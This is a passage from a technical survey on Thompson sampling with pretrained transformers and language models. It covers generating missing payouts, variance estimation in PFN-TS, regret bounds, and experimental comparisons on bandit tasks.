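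New arms are also a problem. *Pretraining Decision Transformers with Reward Prediction for In-Context Multi-task Structured Bandit Learning* (Mukherjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained to predict each arm's reward, partly because the best arm is often unknown in real data. In their experiments, the network adapted to new tasks as long as most arms were the same as in training, but it no longer learned the structure that the tasks shared when many arms were new.

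More recent evidence comes from optimisation, where a player tries to find the maximum of an unknown function in few evaluations. Geminiani and Klein (2026) train a transformer to choose the next point to evaluate from a list of candidates in *IQS-BO*. They draw a function from a prior, give the network some noisy evaluations, and use the candidate with the highest true value as the label. The loss is again cross-entropy, and by the same derivation the ideal network outputs the posterior probability that each candidate is the best on the list.

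The network then evaluates the candidate most likely to be the best, instead of drawing one at random. This can still lead to exploration when there are more than two candidates. Suppose one has a known value of 0.61, and two others have independent estimates of 0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The known candidate is the best with probability 0.28 and each of the others with probability 0.36, so the network picks one of the uncertain candidates despite its lower estimate. With only two candidates and symmetric uncertainty, the network always picks the one with the higher estimate.

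On problems with 3 to 200 dimensions, IQS-BO matched or beat standard Gaussian-process methods and other pretrained networks, and proposed points 10 to 1,000 times faster than most of them. Geminiani and Klein also widened the training prior by adding functions with narrow peaks, flat steps or stretched inputs to the usual Gaussian-process samples. This improved results, even on functions outside the training prior, and helped most when there were few evaluations. The result supports training on more varied tasks, but it doesn't show that the probabilities were accurate on the unfamiliar functions. The method uses only the top-ranked candidate, and a network can rank candidates well while being badly overconfident about them.

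## Can a model that only predicts outcomes supply posterior samples?

A decision-pretrained transformer learns from labels that mark the best arm in each training task. Outside simulations, people rarely know the best arm. Records of past payouts are much easier to find, and a model can learn to forecast the next payout from them. But such a forecast can't be used directly for Thompson sampling, because it mixes uncertainty about the arm's mean with the noise in a single payout. For success-or-failure payouts, the forecast is a single number, which can't distinguish the fair coin from the all-or-nothing coin in an earlier section because it was 50% for both.

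The coins differed in how their forecasts changed after a toss, so changes in a model's forecasts contain information that a single forecast lacks. A player can extract this information by feeding the model imaginary payouts and seeing where the forecasts settle, or by measuring how much the forecasts moved as real payouts came in.

### Generating the missing payouts

Cai and colleagues treat uncertainty about an arm as uncertainty about the payouts the player has not seen. A player who saw all $T$ payouts that an arm would give over the whole task would know the arm's average payout exactly. The method uses a forecasting model to fill in the missing payouts, and each round goes as follows.

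1. Give the model one arm's payouts so far, along with any description of the arm.
2. Draw the next payout at random from the model's forecast, and add it to the record as if it were real.
3. Repeat step 2 until the record has $T$ payouts, then take their average.
4. Do the same for every arm, and pull the arm with the highest average.
5. Delete the generated payouts and add the real one to the record of the arm that gave it.

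For an untried arm with a uniform prior on its success rate, the correct forecast after $s$ successes in $k$ payouts is $(s+1)/(k+2)$. If a model generates payouts from this forecast and counts each one before generating the next, the first is a success with probability 1/2. A success raises the next forecast to 2/3, and a failure lowers it to 1/3. Early payouts shift later ones in the same direction, so each run settles near its own long-run success rate. After $m$ generated payouts, every number of successes from 0 to $m$ is equally likely. For large $m$, their average is almost exactly a uniform draw between 0 and 1, which is what Thompson sampling would draw for this arm.

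The same holds for any correct model, by the product rule of probability. After $n$ real payouts,

$$p(Y_{n+1},\dots,Y_T\mid Y_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=n+1}^{T} p(Y_i\mid Y_{1:i-1}).$$

The generated payouts have the same joint distribution as the real missing ones, given what the player has seen, so their average has the same distribution as the arm's true average. The player therefore pulls each arm with the posterior probability that it has the highest average over the $T$ payouts, without writing down a prior or a likelihood. The highest average can differ slightly from the highest mean.

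Filling in every record in every round takes a lot of computation, so in most of their experiments Cai and colleagues generate only 500 payouts per arm and average them. On a news-recommendation task, this version had about the same regret as the full one.

### Shortcuts that fail

Several published methods skip the generation and draw a single next payout for each arm from the forecast. Russo and colleagues' warning about drawing outcomes instead of success rates applies to these methods. Another shortcut draws many payouts from the same forecast without adding them to the record. The table shows what each method does with arms A and B from the first section. The early record has six successes in ten pulls of A and no pulls of B. The late record has 1,000 pulls of each, with 583 successes for A and 500 for B. Every forecast is exactly right, and a fair coin breaks ties.

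| Value the player compares | Chance of pulling B, early | Chance of pulling B, late |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior draw | 41.7% | 0.01% |
| Average of 500 payouts generated in sequence | 41.7% | 1.6% |
| Average of 500 separate draws from one forecast | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| One draw from the forecast | 45.8% | 45.9% |

A player who draws single payouts keeps pulling B almost half the time, however clear the evidence. With 500 separate draws, the noise averages out, but so does the uncertainty about the arm, so the player is nearly greedy from the start. Cai and colleagues tested both shortcuts with the same trained network they used for their own method. Single draws led to linear regret, and averaging separate draws did poorly in the long run. They point out that the papers proposing single draws used benchmarks with almost no noise in the payouts, which would have hidden the problem.

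The sequential method also explores too much in later rounds if the player averages only the 500 generated payouts. That average has a standard deviation of about 0.022 even when the player knows the arm's success rate exactly, and more data never reduces this noise. The resulting regret grows linearly but is small. Over 10,000 rounds, it comes to about 3 for two arms whose success rates differ by 0.083, and about 50 for arms that differ by 0.02. Generating longer records reduces this loss.

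### From prediction loss to regret

A trained model's forecasts are only approximately right. Cai and colleagues measure its quality by the log-loss of its forecasts, added up over every position in an arm's record:

$$\ell(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln \hat p\,(Y_t\mid Y_{1:t-1})\right].$$

By the product rule, this sum is the log-loss of the joint forecast for the whole record, so training a model to predict the next payout at every position improves its joint forecasts. In tests by Osband and colleagues, the quality of joint forecasts predicted regret much better than the quality of marginal forecasts did.

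If $p^*$ is the true distribution of payouts, the excess loss is $\ell(\hat p)-\ell(p^*)$. For payouts between 0 and 1, independent arms, and a true distribution that does not depend on the order of an arm's payouts, the expected regret per round is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{2T}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{2}\big(\ell(\hat p)-\ell(p^*)\big)}.$$

The earlier bound for a wrong prior is the special case in which the model applies Bayes' rule with that prior. The same proof works for models that are not Bayesian, including those whose forecasts depend on the order of the payouts.

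With 10 arms, 1,000 rounds and an excess loss of 0.01, the bound is 0.107 + 0.224 = 0.331 per round. An excess loss of 0.01 is very small because it is the total over all 1,000 forecasts in a record. If all were equally inaccurate and the success rates were near 1/2, each forecast would be off by only about 0.2 percentage points. Errors of one percentage point would push the bound above 1, the largest possible loss per round. The penalty would be as small as the first term if the excess loss were $\ln K/T$, or 0.0023.

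Outside simulations, nobody knows the loss of the true distribution, so a designer can compare two models' losses to find which has the smaller penalty, but cannot calculate the penalty itself.

Cai and colleagues also prove that, however the player has chosen the pulls so far, the KL divergence of the generated records from the exact posterior, averaged over histories, is at most $K$ times the excess loss. The paper prints the divergence as $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, where $P$ is the exact posterior and $Q$ the sampler's distribution, but the proof bounds $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$. Phan and colleagues' first theorem shows that a sampler with a small $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ can still pull the wrong arm at a constant rate.

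### Tests against an oracle

In the simulated task, each arm has two known features and an unknown success rate, drawn from a distribution with two equally likely peaks, at about 7% and 93%. Cai and colleagues trained a small network on 2,500 arms with up to 500 outcomes each. Its inputs were the arm's features, the average outcome so far and a number that depends on the count of outcomes, so its forecasts cannot depend on the order of the outcomes.

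They compared it with an oracle, a Thompson sampler that uses the true prior. With ten arms, the network's regret, averaged over 500 runs, was almost as low as the oracle's. They also tested its intervals on 1,000 arms not seen in training. For each arm, they generated 250 averages and checked how often the resulting interval contained the true value. The intervals' coverage and width nearly matched the oracle's. A model restricted to Beta priors had substantially worse coverage.

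The main coverage test used arms with no payouts, so it mostly checks whether the network had learned the prior. Cai and colleagues report a similar pattern after some payouts. The test arms also came from the same distribution as the training arms, so the experiment does not measure what happens when the distributions differ.

Another experiment compared this approach with a DPT with nearly the same architecture. The two had similar regret with 2,500 training arms, but with only 25, the network that predicted payouts had much lower regret. A best-arm label for ten arms carries at most 2.3 nats of information, while the payouts also show how much better one arm is than another.

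The news task uses headlines and clicks from about 11,400 articles in a Microsoft dataset. Each task offers ten new articles, and the player may use their headlines before anyone has clicked. A small language model processes each headline and passes its output to a network that forecasts clicks. Cai and colleagues shifted the click rates to centre on 0.5, which probably made the differences between articles larger than in real use.

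On 2,280 unseen articles, intervals from every version of the generation method reached their stated coverage without any correction. An ensemble of 50 networks had extremely poor coverage because its members disagree only about the average click rate of articles with a given headline. Suppose articles with a certain kind of headline have click rates that average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After thousands of such articles, the networks will all predict 0.5, but the player still won't know whether today's article is at 0.4 or 0.6. Adding fixed random prior functions to the ensemble gave roughly calibrated intervals, but only after tuning the functions' scale.

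The method that read headlines had the lowest regret, but it was only modestly better than ordinary Thompson sampling with a uniform prior and no headlines. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the quality of the intervals than for the value of the headlines.

### When the best arm depends on the customer

In many applications the player also sees each customer's features before choosing an arm. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to this case. The model generates the features of future customers and the payouts that every arm would have given to every customer. The player then uses the completed table to fit a policy, which is a rule that maps a customer's features to an arm. The player applies the policy to the current customer and discards the table.

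Their regret bound per round is

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\,H}{2T}} + \sqrt{2L},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the choices that the fitted policy would make for the $T$ customers, and $L$ is the excess loss summed over all arms. The same total enters the bound for ordinary bandits as $\sqrt{L/2}$, so the penalty is twice as large here. With two arms and a linear policy with $d$ weights, $H$ is at most of order $d\ln T$, even though there are infinitely many such policies. Uncertainty counts in $H$ only if it could change which arm some customer gets.

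The bound assumes that the player knows the distribution of customers' features. Regret is relative to the policy the player would fit to complete data, so a player who chooses a poor class of policies can have low regret and still earn little. But the player can build constraints, such as a fairness rule, into the fitting step without changing the guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 500 simulated tasks and 500 news tasks, each with ten arms and 500 rounds. It had clearly lower regret than greedy play, $\epsilon$-greedy and softmax exploration (which picks arms at random, favouring those with higher forecasts), all of which used the same network. It also beat linear Thompson sampling and a linear upper-confidence-bound method, but those two could not learn from earlier tasks. The comparison with the methods that shared its network is therefore better evidence for generation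 itself.

### Estimating the posterior from past forecasts

General-purpose networks that predict one column of a table from the others have trouble generating future customers because they don't model the features themselves. TabPFN, one of the best known, is a prior-data fitted network (PFN) trained on synthetic datasets from a very broad prior. It outputs a forecast for a new dataset in one pass. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Petrone and colleagues, 2026) estimates the posterior of such a network from its past forecasts.

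Consider an arm with success rate $\theta$, and let $g_k$ be the forecast after $k$ payouts. For large $k$, the next payout moves the forecast by about $(Y-\theta)/k$, a change with variance $\theta(1-\theta)/k^2$. With endless data the forecast would end up at $\theta$. The uncertainty that remains after $n$ payouts is therefore the variance of all the changes still to come:

$$\sum_{k>n}\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{k^2}\approx\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}.$$

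The changes so far reveal the numerator. If $\Delta_k = g_k-g_{k-1}$, the posterior is approximately normal with mean $g_n$ and variance $V_n/n$, where

$$V_n = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n k^2\Delta_k^2.$$

The approximation is rough for short records. Suppose arm A's ten payouts alternate between success and failure, except that the last two are both successes. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.117, compared with 0.137 for the exact posterior. Reordering the same payouts changes the formula's result slightly.

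The method also requires that the forecasts do not drift in a predictable direction. Exact Bayesian forecasts have this martingale property, but earlier researchers found that TabPFN's forecasts violate it, and tests of a weaker condition were inconclusive. Fortini and colleagues prove their result under a still weaker condition, in which drifts may cancel out. They trained a small transformer on coin-toss sequences, and its forecasts were consistent with this condition. The evidence for TabPFN is indirect, namely that its intervals came close to their stated coverage as the datasets grew.

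### PFN-TS

The formula needs one forecast for every prefix of the data, which is too slow for a player who needs new draws in every round. Tan, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *PFN-TS*, use only prefixes of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Write $t_0<t_1<\dots<t_J$ for these sizes and $m_t$ for the forecast mean after the first $t$ payouts. Their estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{t_j\,t_{j-1}}{t_j-t_{j-1}}\,\big(m_{t_j}-m_{t_{j-1}}\big)^2,$$

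and the player draws the arm's value from a normal distribution with mean $m_{t_J}$ and variance $\hat V/t_J$. With 1,000 payouts this takes 9 forecasts instead of 1,000. The draw uses only the data up to the last prefix, which would be 512 payouts here, so the player ignores up to half of the record and explores somewhat more as a result.

Tan and colleagues prove that $\hat V$ converges to the right value, but extremely slowly. Suppose the forecast is the average payout and the noise is Gaussian. Each term in the sum is then the noise variance times an independent squared standard normal variable, so with $J$ terms the relative error of $\hat V$ is about $\sqrt{2/J}$. With 512 payouts there are eight terms, the typical error is 50%, and the estimate is less than half the correct value in about 14% of cases. With 8,192 payouts the typical error is still 41%. The ordinary sample variance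 of 512 payouts has a typical error of about 6%.

Despite this, PFN-TS did very well in experiments. It used TabICL, a network similar to TabPFN, without any training or tuning for the task. Each experiment lasted about 10,000 rounds with five runs per method, and the baselines included Thompson sampling with linear models, neural networks and several kinds of decision trees. Among the seven methods, PFN-TS had an average rank of 1.375 on eight synthetic tasks and 1.875 on eight classification datasets. It had the lowest average regret on six of the eight in each group. The table shows some of the results.

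| Task | PFN-TS | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman (nonlinear, synthetic) | 233 | 680 (Bayesian trees) |
| Linear (synthetic) | 261 | 67 (linear Thompson sampling) |
| Rewards drawn from a Bayesian tree prior | 51.2 | 50.9 (Bayesian trees) |
| EEGEyeState | 626 | 2,113 (boosted trees) |
| Covertype | 3,441 | 3,458 (linear Thompson sampling) |
| Shuttle | 681 | 108 (Bayesian trees) |

The ranks don't show how large the differences are. PFN-TS won by a wide margin on EEGEyeState and on most of the six synthetic tasks built from Friedman functions (standard nonlinear test functions). On Covertype, its lead of 17 was far smaller than the reported uncertainty of 458.

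Much of the advantage probably comes from better predictions rather than better exploration. Tan and colleagues tested two other policies with the same network. One always chose the arm with the highest predicted reward, and the other sampled a single noisy reward for each arm. The single-reward policy did much worse, as Cai and colleagues also found in their experiments. The greedy policy was competitive on tasks where the network quickly learned the rewards, but PFN-TS still did better on the harder ones.

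Accurate intervals and low regret went together in the two cases the researchers checked. In a separate test without a bandit, 95% intervals from PFN-TS covered the true mean too rarely when the rewards were linear, and PFN-TS also clearly lost on the linear bandit task. On the nonlinear Friedman function, where PFN-TS had the lowest regret, its coverage was close to 95% and its intervals were much shorter than those from a Bayesian tree model.

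Tan and colleagues also replayed data from a trial of an app for people at risk of hazardous drinking. In the trial, 349 participants received one of three notification options at random each day for 30 days. PFN-TS had the highest estimated value at the end of the replay, but was worse than the Bayesian tree method at shorter horizons. Replay only approximates real use, because the algorithm learns only from days when its choice matched the option the participant received.

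### The failure on Shuttle

On the Shuttle dataset, PFN-TS came sixth of the seven methods, and the reported uncertainty of 572 suggests that a few runs went very badly. Shuttle has seven classes of very unequal size, so most arms give no reward for a long time. Tan and colleagues suspect that the poor result comes from how the arms are represented, and note that the variance estimate can be poor when the data on an arm carry little information.

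The estimate can fail badly. Suppose an arm has failed eight times in a row and the forecasts are exactly right for a uniform prior. The forecast probabilities of success after 2, 4 and 8 failures are then 1/4, 1/6 and 1/10. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.063, while the exact value is 0.090. If another arm is known to succeed 40% of the time, exact Thompson sampling tries the failing arm in about 1% of rounds. With a normal approximation that uses the formula's standard deviation, it does so about once in a million rounds. Correcting the standard deviation would raise this only to about 0.05% of rounds, because the exact posterior has a much longer upper tail than a normal distribution.

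If the network forecasts the same value at every prefix, the estimated variance is zero and the player cannot correct a low forecast. Tan and colleagues suggest setting a minimum variance or borrowing information from other arms.

### A guarantee too weak to explain the results

Tan and colleagues prove that the Bayesian regret of PFN-TS is at most that of exact Thompson sampling plus

$$2B\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\varepsilon_t.$$

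Here $2B$ bounds the expected difference in reward between any two arms, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the largest total variation distance between the two players' choice probabilities in round $t$. As in the proof of Simchowitz and colleagues, once the two players choose different arms, they can differ in every later round, so the factor $T-t+1$ counts the rounds from $t$ through $T$.

With 10,000 rounds and an error of 0.001 in every round, the sum is about 50,000, so the extra term is about $100{,}000B$. The theorem's assumption already limits regret to $20{,}000B$, so the bound adds nothing unless the error stays below about 0.0002.

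The real errors are surely much larger. If an arm's estimated mean is one standard deviation below its rival's, and the variance estimate is 40% too low, the player picks that arm 10% of the time instead of 16%. A typical mistake in $\hat V$ therefore causes an error of 0.06. The theorem also takes the worst case over all possible histories, and the arm with eight failures alone contributes an error of 0.01. Finally, the theorem averages over tasks drawn from the network's training prior, which may not resemble the real datasets.

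The bound of Cai and colleagues avoids the growing factor, but it doesn't apply to PFN-TS, which forms samples differently. For now, the support for PFN-TS comes from its experiments.

### Language models as forecasters

A language model can also forecast payouts from a record in its prompt, without training on bandits. Its forecasts depend on the order of the record and may not match any Bayesian model. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of such a forecast's uncertainty is epistemic.

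The method asks the model an extra question, draws an answer from the model's own forecast, and adds both to the prompt. It then measures the remaining uncertainty about the original outcome, averaged over possible answers. If the model is Bayesian, this average is never smaller than the aleatoric uncertainty, so subtracting it from the total uncertainty gives an epistemic estimate that is never too high. To bring the model closer to Bayesian, the method averages its forecasts over shuffled versions of the record. It also rejects extra questions that change the average forecast too much.

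The estimate can be far too low. For the untried arm B, the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.083 is epistemic. If the extra question is about another pull of B, the variance remaining after the imagined answer is 0.222, so the estimate is 0.028, a third of the true epistemic variance. The estimate equals the expected reduction in variance from one more pull, which the first section used to compare the arms for active learning. As the number of pulls $n$ grows, the estimate shrinks as $1/n^2$, while the true epistemic variance shrinks as $1/n$.

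The test uses a bandit with five arms. The best arm succeeds with probability $p+0.1$ and the others with probability $p-0.1$. The player pulls the arm with the highest value of the forecast mean plus $\alpha$ times an estimate of either the total or the epistemic variance. The table gives the average regret per round, which can't exceed 0.2.

| $p$ and $\alpha$ | Total variance | Epistemic variance |
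|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 2 | 0.100 | 0.087 |
| 0.5 and 5 | 0.100 | 0.124 |
| 0.6 and 2 | 0.035 | 0.068 |
| 0.6 and 5 | 0.158 | 0.105 |
| 0.7 and 2 | 0.076 | 0.050 |
| 0.7 and 5 | 0.151 | 0.092 |

A bonus based on total variance never stops rewarding noisy arms. With $p=0.7$, the best arm has a variance of 0.16 and the others 0.24. With $\alpha=5$, even a player who knew every success rate exactly would score the best arm at 1.6 and the others at 1.8, and so would never choose the best arm. With $p=0.6$ and $\alpha=5$, the scores are tied at 1.75.

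The epistemic bonus had lower average regret in four of the six settings, but the differences between runs were large. The evidence is stronger for the worst 30% of runs. In those runs, the player using total variance lost at least 0.195 per round in every setting, close to the maximum, while the player using epistemic variance lost between 0.092 and 0.152.

UCB1, which needs no language model, had an average regret of 0.094 for every $p$. The epistemic player beat UCB1 with $\alpha=2$, but not consistently with $\alpha=5$. In the worst 30% of runs, UCB1 did better in five of the six settings. The test shows that separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps a language-model player, but not that such a player is a good way to solve a simple bandit.

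Jayasekera and colleagues also generated future data with the language model, as in the method of Cai and colleagues, and fitted a simple statistical model to the result. The estimates depended heavily on the choice of statistical model, and the total uncertainty did not match the language model's own forecasts. Unlike the networks of Cai and colleagues, the language model had not been trained on complete records from similar tasks, so its training had not optimized its long-run forecasts for this kind of problem.
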